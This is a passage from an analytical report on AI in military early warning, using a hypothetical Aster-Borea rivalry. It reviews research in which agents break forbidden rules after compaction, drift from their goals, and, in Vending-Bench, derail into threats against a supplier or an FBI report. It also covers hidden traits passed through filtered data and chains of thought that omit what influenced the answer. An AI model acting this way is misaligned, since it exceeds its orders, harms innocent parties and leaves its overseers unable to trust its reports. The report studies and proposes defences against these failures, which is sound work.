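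Armed forces also struggle to use the ordinary data they collect. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng 2023), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites a survey in which only 13 per cent of active-duty American personnel said their agency could label data effectively. The pictures a high-flying drone takes from steep angles are little help in training software for a low-flying one. A simulator can show a tank from any angle and in any light, and it can label every picture automatically because the developer specified what is in it.

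Deng describes three ways to produce synthetic data. Developers can write rules that fill a table with plausible values, such as the times and sizes of messages on a network. They can simulate many actors that react to one another, such as ships or officials, and record what happens. Or they can train a generative model on real examples and have it produce new ones. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove noise from corrupted pictures and can then turn noise into a new picture.

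In 2023 Deng described military use of synthetic data as mostly experimental. *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, Mantellassi's report on a seminar the same institute held in October 2024, describes it as increasingly prevalent, mainly in training models for identification, targeting and planning. Neither source gives a figure for how widespread it is.

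### Learning the simulator instead of the world

Simulators differ from the world in small ways, and a capable model may come to rely on those differences. Deng calls this the "reality gap". Suppose Aster trains a detector to tell Borean missile launchers from inflatable decoys, using simulated images in which the launchers cast slightly sharper shadows. The detector learns to identify launchers by their sharper shadows. It scores 99 per cent in testing because the test images come from the same simulator. But in Borea the sharpness of shadows depends on the weather, so the detector reports a field of decoys as a missile brigade on a sunny day and classifies a real brigade as decoys under cloud.

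The detector has made much the same mistake as the agent that ran past the coin, and testing it on real photographs would expose the mistake. However, Aster may have only 20 real photographs. Testing on those would almost certainly reveal a detector that is wrong half the time, but a detector that is wrong once in 50 would have a two-in-three chance of getting all 20 right.

A classifier can perform poorly on views missing from its training data. In a US Army Research Laboratory experiment summarised by Deng, a classifier trained on pictures taken from the ground did badly on pictures taken from directly overhead, and did better as the camera moved to lower angles. The experiment tested the effect of camera angle, not the difference between simulated and real images, so it is only indirect evidence of a reality gap. It also shows why developers want synthetic data, since a simulator could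 supply the missing overhead views.

Developers sometimes make synthetic data unrealistic on purpose. Deng notes that showing a system an unnaturally large number of rare attacks on a network improves the system's chance of detecting them. But this can also make its alarms seem more reliable than they are. Suppose half the launcher movements in a synthetic dataset come before an attack, and a detector catches 99 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. In the synthetic data, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only one movement in 10,000 comes before an attack in reality, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for every true one, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct, even though its accuracy on each kind of movement hasn't changed. Engineers can correct the detector's stated confidence if they know the true rate of attacks, but nobody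 knows that rate for attacks by a nuclear-armed rival.

Records of past conflicts are also incomplete because, as Balakrishnan and colleagues report, very little data on what calms a crisis is gathered systematically. A simulator built from such records could let too many crises end in war, and a model trained on its output would warn of war too often. That would add to any bias a language model had already absorbed from strategic writing.

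### Model collapse

Models can also deteriorate when developers repeatedly train new ones on the output of their predecessors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases disappear first, because any finite sample may leave them out, and the next model then cannot learn them. Eventually the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. In one of their tests, a small language model received a prompt about the building of medieval church towers. The first version continued with a muddled passage about churches, while the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

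A simple example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose Aster measures daily traffic at a Borean missile base, and the measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An analyst fits a curve to 100 real measurements by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those measurements most probable. The analyst then draws 100 artificial measurements from the fitted curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial ones, and repeats the process.

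Each fit tends to underestimate the variance (how spread out the values are) slightly, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average instead of the true one. With *n* samples, the expected variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the variance of the curve they came from. With 100 samples per round, that ratio is 0.99, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

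The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it falls to about 0.605 of its original size. A day that was three standard deviations from the average is now nearly five away (3 ÷ 0.605). The probability of a day at least that unusual falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million. The real base has such a day about once a year, but under the final curve it would have one about every 3,800 years.

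If Aster trains a warning model on examples drawn from the curve, those examples will contain almost no unusual days, and the model may fail to recognise the traffic that precedes an attack. If Aster instead uses the curve to define what is normal, Borea's annual exercise will look unprecedented and could cause a false alarm.

A few unusual runs raise the average to 37 per cent. In the median run, the variance falls to about 13 per cent. The curve's centre also shifts, typically by several tenths of the original standard deviation, so busy days may come to look less rare than quiet ones, or the reverse.

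In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) estimate variance by dividing by *n* − 1 rather than *n*, which stops the average variance from shrinking. Individual runs still collapse because random rises and falls do not cancel out. For example, a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of the original value. But they found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. The table applies the maximum-likelihood calculation to several cases and leaves out random shifts in the distribution's centre.

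| Training data in each round | Rounds | Variance left | Chance of the rare day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real measurements only | n/a | 100% | 1 in 370 |
| 100 artificial | 10 | 90% | 1 in 620 |
| 100 artificial | 100 | 37% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 10,000 artificial | 100 | 99% | 1 in 390 |
| 90 artificial, 10 newly measured | 100 | 95% | 1 in 480 |

Frontier models train on far more than 10,000 samples, and nobody is likely to repeat the process 100 times, so a general collapse seems unlikely. Rare items are more likely to disappear. Suresh and colleagues derive a formula for words under which an item that appears three times in the original data has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that appears 300 times is almost certain to survive. A new launcher might appear in only three pictures in a military dataset that contains millions of pictures of lorries.

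### Whether keeping real data solves it

The usual reply is that developers can keep the real data. In the table's last row, ten new measurements per round are enough to keep the rare day almost as likely as it was. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10 per cent of the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites many studies in which the error stayed within bounds when generated data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

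By contrast, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its developers add data. The findings are compatible, because a model that stops improving does not necessarily get worse from one generation to the next. For a warning system, forgetting rare events is the greater danger, and keeping real data largely prevents it.

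The kind of synthetic data also seems to matter. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, each for a single round. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained on mixtures containing invented textbooks did less well and showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. This may be because rephrased pages stay closer to something a person wrote.

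*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains small models entirely on synthetic text, which other models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The small models were competitive with others of similar size trained on far more text, but lagged on tests of broad knowledge. For a fifth of the training questions about facts, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or hedge. The developers reasoned that without such examples, a model learns that every question has a confident answer. Aster's developers would likewise need examples in which the right output is that the evidence doesn't show what the launchers are doing.

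Results also depend on how developers choose training data from a mix of real and generated material. In a test of image generators, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) combined 32,768 original photographs with 10,000 generated images and 10,000 new photographs. A model trained on 40,000 of these images chosen by a method based on entropy, a measure of variety, did much better than one trained on 40,000 chosen at random. It also did better than a model trained only on the original photographs.

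*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists warning signs that developers can monitor, including falling variety and early deterioration on rare cases. Xie and Hu also point out that generating data at a low temperature removes rare events. The low temperature that reduced escalation in Elbaum and Panter's war game would therefore make training data less varied.

Model collapse therefore looks avoidable when the training data describe something an army can keep observing, such as traffic at a base. But there are no real data on a nuclear exchange, so a model trained on simulated exchanges again depends on the simulator being right.

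### Traits that pass between models

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A second model, the student, trains on the rest without seeing the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before this training.

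Removing suspicious content from military data would not prevent this effect. Xie and Hu note that it also appeared when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning, and that a teacher with harmful traits could pass those on too. Suppose Aster instructs a model to play an aggressive Borea in war games, and engineers leave that instruction in place when they use the model to generate tables of radar readings. A reviewer would see only plausible numbers, but a warning model trained on the tables might become more likely to interpret an ambiguous reading as an attack, which would produce false alarms. A teacher instructed to play a harmless Borea might cause missed warnings in the same way. Nobody has published a test of either case, and a result about a preference for cats may not carry over to judgements about missiles.

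The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and mostly disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and use. In one set-up, training raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 9 to 50 per cent when the instructions matched, but the share was only 13 to 20 per cent when they did not. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. Yet a defence ministry that adapts a commercial model might well choose LoRA because it is cheap, and would have good reason to use the same instructions throughout.

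Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026) showed in November that training on numbers can also change how a model processes pictures. They tested 56 students of a model that handles both text and images. In 53 of them, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average move was about 5 per cent of the distance between pictures of that thing and pictures of similar things. This change is small, and they did not test whether the students misidentified any pictures. They used LoRA too, so the result does not answer Nief and colleagues' objection.

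Student models mostly picked up the teacher model's topic but not its attitude to that topic. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that hated cats, students named the cat as an animal they loved in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. If the same happens with military topics, even a teacher instructed to distrust reports of missile launches could make its student more likely to report a launch.

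Developers can reduce the risk by building the teacher and student from different base models, since the original experiments found no effect in that case. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different base models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. Testing the student for the teacher's trait can also fail. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may acquire a related trait instead, such as a liking for a different colour. A more promising check is to examine the changes that training made inside the student, which let Amjith and colleagues identify the hidden trait in nearly every case.

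### AI-made content in the intelligence itself

Even a model trained on flawless data can reach a false conclusion from a fake photograph it receives after deployment. Human analysts can make the same mistake. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, intelligence agencies already use software that scans social media for signs of violence, and this software could pick up fabricated posts.

The 2026 war with Iran produced many fabrications. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) describes fake videos of attacks on the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. One post claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk the ship, and US Central Command replied that the missiles "didn't even come close". A pro-China account shared a fake picture of an American refuelling aircraft that militants had supposedly shot down. A clip of a downed Israeli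 F-35, which drew millions of views, came from a video game rather than from AI.

These fakes circulated in public, but there is no public evidence that any of them entered an intelligence system or influenced a military decision. American commanders could contact the carrier's crew to check whether it was on fire. A fake would be more dangerous if its target could not check it. Suppose a video shows a Borean frigate burning after an Asterian attack while jamming has cut the frigate's communications. Borea's leaders might have to decide whether to retaliate before they could find out that the ship was unharmed.

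Reality Defender, a company that sells software for detecting fakes, inserted AI-made media into a NATO experiment in late 2025 and found that even experienced planners could be fooled. The company has a commercial interest in that finding, and GovConWire's report gives no figures for how often the planners were deceived.

Fakes can also cause missed warnings, because people who expect fakes may disbelieve real evidence. An analyst who has already rejected 50 fabricated launch videos, for example, may be slow to accept the real one. GovConWire cites a study of the war in Ukraine in which some people dismissed genuine footage as fake. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, sees the same loss of confidence among military and civilian leaders.

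AI-written forecasts can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. "Synthetic foresight" is a recent term for AI-generated scenarios of what an adversary might do next. Readers may mistake these scenarios for predictions. Suppose an Asterian officer asks a model for 20 ways a standoff could develop, and six of them end with Borea putting its nuclear forces on alert. A colleague summarises this as a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear alert. The figure is only the share of scenarios that ended in an alert, but another model later retrieves the summary from a database and uses it as intelligence.

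The forecast could then help cause what it describes. Aster raises its alert level as a precaution, and Borea notices and does the same. Aster's satellites detect the Borean alert, which is real, and the forecast appears to have come true. So far, the evidence for this danger consists of reasoning and fictional scenarios. A staff that uses scenarios well may also benefit from them, since they can reveal peaceful outcomes that nobody had considered. To prevent the loop, an agency would have to record which database entries a model wrote and keep invented scenarios separate from observations. Those records would also let it remove machine-written reports before training its next model.

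## Drift in long-running agents

Agent drift is an agent's gradual departure from its instructions during long operation, and it can happen even if the agent was trained well. In one form, goal drift, the agent loses its goal or replaces it with another. The Pentagon's planned battle-management agents would presumably have to work for days or weeks at a time, and an agent that behaved well at first may have earned its commander's trust by the time it drifts.

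Researchers have reproduced several kinds of drift, but almost entirely on civilian tasks. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that models advising commanders may drift in ways their operators cannot detect. Neither they nor the experimental papers on drift report a case of this happening. But militaries are secretive, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety.

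### Telling drift from other faults

Suppose Aster has instructed an agent to mark every unconfirmed report as unconfirmed, and in its third week the agent passes one on unmarked. Drift is only one possible explanation. The agent may have learned the wrong goal in training, such as marking only reports from informal sources, in which case it would have made the same mistake on its first day. The model may be out of date, because Borea's navy now sends rumours in a format it once used only for confirmed orders. Or the omission may be a random error, since a language model's output is partly random.

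Aster's engineers could tell these apart by running the same report through the agent many times, first after a restart with only the original instructions, then with its accumulated record restored.

| Cause | After a restart | With the old record restored |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Nearly always marks the report | Nearly always marks the report |
| Drift | Marks the report | Often omits the mark |
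| Wrong goal learned in training | Omits the mark | Omits the mark |
| Outdated model | Omits the mark, but handles reports in the old format correctly | Same |

Engineers often look for outdated models by comparing incoming data with the training data. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) argues that such monitoring suits agents poorly, partly because there is often no known right answer to compare their work with. An agent can also drift when the incoming data do not change.

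### How an agent loses its instructions

A language model has no memory of its earlier steps, so at each step the software around it supplies a transcript of the instructions, the agent's past actions and their results for the model to continue from. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls this software the harness and reports that the harness, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

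As an agent's transcript grows, it can influence the agent more than the instructions do, because models tend to continue the patterns they find in a text. An agent with one paragraph of orders and 200 patrol recommendations in its transcript may recommend another patrol even when the orders call for something else.

Eventually the transcript becomes too long, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. This is called compaction. Developers design it to keep the current task going, so the summary may leave out a prohibition that has not come up for two days.

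Errors can also enter an agent's stored notes. If an agent records that a Borean ship is armed when it is not, its later steps will start from that false statement, and so will any other agent that reads the notes. The evidence for this comes from single agents, not from agents that share memory. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an earlier system in which perception errors grew into a consistent but false picture of the world.

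Finally, an agent can pick up drift from another agent's record. This could happen when a new model takes over a task midway, for example if an armed force changed suppliers during an operation.

### Compounding errors

Long tasks are difficult even without drift, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99.9 per cent of steps right therefore completes 1,000 steps without error 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

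| Right at each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The agent could make an error in only about one step in 100,000 if it were to have a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to task length, measured in human working time. On this model, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

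The calculation treats every error as fatal, though many are harmless or easy to correct. It also assumes that one error does not make the next more likely, which several experiments contradict. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the transcript. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 study also found that this effect disappears when models reason before they answer. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older or smaller models on artificial tasks. Accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long runs to 44 per cent in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first mistake.

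It is unclear whether agents generally do better or worse than the simple model predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks and 22 per cent of tasks about four times as long, where compounding would predict 33 per cent. But the average completion rate for all ten models in the study fell from 76.3 per cent on the short tasks to 50.5 per cent on the longer ones, where compounding would predict about 34 per cent.

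Ord has since withdrawn the idea of a constant failure rate because the rate seems to fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data cannot establish a falling rate either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1 per cent risk of failure at each step and half carry a 1 per cent risk. The average risk at the first step is 0.55 per cent. After 500 steps nearly all the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 0.11 per cent, although the risk within each task has not changed. In Zhao's experiments on two models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, partly because the longer tasks came with longer lists to search. A short trial may therefore overstate how reliably an agent will begin a long assignment.

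Clustering also concentrates errors in fewer agents. Suppose 100 agents take 1,000 steps each and make 100 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 37 agents make none, 37 make one and 26 make more, though seldom more than four. If each error makes further errors by the same agent more likely, 98 agents might make none and two might make 50 each. The average is the same, but almost every agent a commander has worked with will appear error-free.

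### Vending-Bench and sudden derailment

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports roughly this second pattern in agents running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and had to order stock by email, set prices, collect cash and pay a $2 daily fee. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

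In that run, the agent treated a promised delivery date as proof that its goods had arrived. When it could not stock the machine, it announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing daily fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. In another run, a Claude 3.5 Haiku agent wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, and wrote to the supplier every day with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Checking the stockroom later would have resolved both problems.

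These agents derailed abruptly after forming one false belief about the state of the world, so "gradual departure" describes them badly. The second case also resembles escalation, because the agent made mounting threats against someone who had done nothing hostile. A few agents recovered, but most did not. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

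All those models are now old. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Andon Labs, the company that created the test, as stating in February 2026 that the best models no longer struggle with long-term coherence. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017 in a harder version of the test that lasts a full simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Agents therefore still run the business far from optimally, but an agent can do a mediocre job all year without drifting. Five runs per model are too few to rule out a derailment that happens once in 50 runs.

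### Goal drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift directly in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, they instructed the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and used emails and news articles to press it to pursue profit. In another, they reversed the goals. They tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition, and compared each agent's purchases with and without this pressure. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right companies without pressure and 60 per cent with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

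With plainly worded instructions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model. Messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by describing what higher profits would do for pensioners. In a military setting, a request to help protect sailors might work similarly.

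In a harder test, researchers told agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares in all 240 runs, and even after 64 rounds its only lapse was a slight failure to sell the wrong ones. Other models were also worse at reversing earlier decisions than at making new ones.

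Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the record with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. These results suggest that agents drift more from copying the pattern in their record than from being far from the original instruction. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, so the researchers call it suggestive.

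Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the investment test on recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, with ten runs in each condition. All except GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, stayed on their goal through 30 rounds of pressure, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift while running the fund for 30 rounds, and gave its record to each newer model, which ran the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually identified the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. When the inherited record included 32 rounds spent on a temporary goal,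 only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others spent new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. A naval agent with the same weakness might recommend no new patrols near Borea but leave its predecessor's in place.

Some models also failed to follow a change of orders. Menon and colleagues had models seek profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote their instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched. In a crisis, the equivalent would be an agent that kept recommending close pursuit of Borean ships after Aster's government had decided to back off.

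It is unclear how far these results extend beyond investing. A smaller test in a simulated emergency room, with five runs in each condition, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. Agents were instructed to put insured patients first but were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift scores measure disobedience rather than harm, and an agent that drifted in this test would arguably have behaved better than one that obeyed.

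Rath's *Agent Drift* gives much more alarming figures, but they come from a simulation of 847 business workflows, which modelled how agents built on GPT-4 and Claude would behave. Task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent in drifting systems, and drift was detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions and cannot show how often real agents drift.

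### Rules lost in summaries

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents can lose a restriction. Each of its nine tests gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request to break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it remained in the transcript, but after a single compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of cases. Each of these two results is based on 189 of the study's 1,323 episodes.

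In a five-model comparison, agents broke a rule 38 per cent of the time when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it. As the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept fell from 88 to 23 per cent. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78 per cent after four rounds.

An agent's good record may not hold when another model writes the summaries it works from. In one comparison, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 per cent of cases when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model. If an armed force tested an agent with one summariser and deployed it with another, the tests might not show how often the agent would break rules in use.

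Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models have learned the general norms in training, so these do not need to be restated. Many of the restrictions that prevent inadvertent escalation are specific rules that no model could infer from general principles, because they reflect a particular rival's sensitivities or a private understanding between governments.

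Prohibitions may also fade even if the conversation is never summarized. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that rules against doing something weaken as a conversation grows, while instructions to do something persist. An agent ordered to watch for intruders and not to provoke them might still watch for them after it stops following the order not to provoke them.

### A naval monitoring agent

Suppose Aster uses an agent to watch a strait where an undersea cable runs. On Monday morning an officer tells it to report suspicious vessels and recommend a response. The officer also tells it never to recommend intercepting Borean survey ships, because the two governments have quietly agreed to leave each other's survey ships alone. The officer gives these instructions in the conversation, so the harness does not protect them from compaction.

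The harness summarises the transcript six times a day. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the restriction, the restriction is more likely than not to be gone by the fourteenth summary, on Wednesday. The compounding model fits well here because a later summary cannot restore what an earlier one has dropped. On Wednesday evening a Borean survey ship slows above the cable. The agent correctly reports the ship's position and speed and recommends an interception. The officer on duty, who was not there on Monday, approves, and Borea sees the interception as a deliberate breach of the agreement by Aster.

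| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The harness shortens the agent's transcript | Routine practice with civilian agents |
| The restriction drops out of the summary | Experiments on office tasks |
| The agent recommends what the restriction forbade | Experiments on office tasks; none at sea |
| An agent that takes over continues the pattern | Experiments in simulated investing, with large differences between models |
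| An officer approves the interception | Not tested in these experiments |
| Borea treats the interception as deliberate | Not tested in these experiments |

The third step has weaker support than Chen's figures may suggest, because those tests ended with a direct request for the forbidden act, whereas nobody asks the naval agent to intercept anything. The agent's order to recommend a response to suspicious vessels may have a similar effect to a direct request, but probably a weaker one on any single occasion. However, that effect could recur every time a survey ship passes.

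If the officer approves, the resulting escalation is inadvertent, because the officer did not know that the interception crossed a line.

### Remedies and their tested effects

The least demanding fix is to exempt the restriction from compaction and reinsert it word for word after every summary. Chen calls this constraint pinning. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process) each time. Pinning did not make agents overcautious, since they completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was only in the transcript. Rules also survived when developers put them in the protected system instructions, or when the harness always kept the oldest part of the transcript.

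Pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote, such as the ban on intercepting survey ships. It can't preserve an admiral's general wish to keep tensions low, which the agent has picked up from a week of corrections. Chen's agents had also obeyed the rule until the summary removed it, and Menon and colleagues' results suggest that repeating an instruction may do less for an agent whose record is already full of contrary behaviour. Once Aster discovers the unwanted recommendations, restarting the agent with a clean record would probably work better than reminding it of the rule, though this is an inference from the two studies.

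Arike and colleagues found that more forceful wording also helps. In Menon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini went from unreliable to consistent when it was told that the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, should serve the goal. But an order to pursue one goal and ignore everything else could be dangerous at sea, where the agent might disregard signs that a Borean ship had stopped because its engine had failed.

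Results conflict on whether keeping the transcript short helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that showing a model only its most recent turns improved performance, because the model saw fewer of its own mistakes. Mittal found that a shorter transcript made performance decline faster. The tasks may explain the difference, since the first study's task did not depend on anything that happened long ago. An agent monitoring a strait needs that earlier information, because an order given on Monday still applies on Wednesday. In the first study, asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem either.

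In Rath's simulations, a combination of remedies reduced drift by 81.5 per cent. But one of those remedies was periodic summarising, which caused real models to lose their rules in Chen's tests.

Another approach is to keep the agent's commitments in ordinary software, where the model cannot forget or rewrite them. Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games whose plan was stored and enforced by code. The agent never abandoned its plan with this store, but did so at essentially every step without it. The comparison covers one game with three runs per version, and one of the three runs without the store produced no usable measurement. The plans the agent kept to did not work, as no version completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

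Aster could store the naval agent's restriction in a separate program that checks every recommendation against a list of Borean survey ships and blocks any interception of them. This would work even if the model had lost Monday's order entirely. But the program would need an accurate list, and it would have to catch recommendations to "approach and inspect", which can mean the same thing to Borea as "intercept".

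## Why faults in opaque models are hard to find

Suppose two programs both mislabel a Borean nuclear-warning radar as ordinary air defence. One consists of written rules, and the other is a neural network, the kind of program behind every language model. An engineer who reads the rules may find the fault before the rule-based program enters service, and an analyst who doubts its report can look up the rule that produced it. Neither can check the network this way. Opacity makes errors more likely to go unnoticed in testing and then in use, though it does not cause them.

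### Why nobody can check a neural network by reading it

Engineers can often trace a failure in conventional software to a particular line. The Patriot battery that missed a Scud at Dhahran counted time in tenths of a second, and its software stored one-tenth as a slightly rounded binary number. The clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick, so after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it was wrong by about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. Readable code doesn't guarantee safety, and the corrected software reached Dhahran a day after the attack. But once engineers had found the error, they could predict exactly when it would recur and could remove it.

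A neural network has no such line. It is a set of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. To produce a word, a computer uses these weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. What the model has learned about radars involves many weights, which also affect its answers about other things. An engineer can see every weight and still not know how the model will label an unfamiliar radar.

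That leaves testing, which can cover only a sample of possible inputs. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. Suppose a model makes no serious errors in 1,000 test reports. A model that makes serious errors in 3 of every 1,000 reports would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing this, so the tested model's true error rate is probably lower. Yet an agency that uses it to produce 100,000 reports a year could still get almost 300 with serious errors.

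Even this estimate holds only when the system is used in conditions like those in the tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a system trained on many landscapes, including the tropics, but tested only in temperate Europe. If developers keep adjusting it to do well in Europe, it may do badly in the tropics. They add that current certification procedures were developed for conventional weapons and offer little clarity on how to measure AI.

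Engineers struggle to predict what a model will do in untested conditions. Solving that problem would not solve the user's, which is to judge whether the recommendation on the screen is sound. Even if engineers established that a model misreads one report in 500, a commander would still not know whether it had misread the report behind the current recommendation.

### What a model's explanation leaves out

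The easiest remedy for opacity is to ask the model for its reasons or read the chain of thought it writes before answering. This helps only if the text includes the factors that determined the answer.

Researchers plant hints in questions to test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with downloadable weights and added misleading hints, such as an opinion about the answer or a clue in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Young was extending a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

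Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their visible answers, by a keyword count. In a follow-up on 10,506 such cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4 per cent the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer. The share ranged from 19.6 per cent for one model to 94.7 per cent for another. Suppose an Asterian file contains a note that the admiral already expects an attack. The model's recommendation might cite only radio traffic, while the admiral's opinion appears somewhere in several pages of reasoning that nobody on the staff has time to read.

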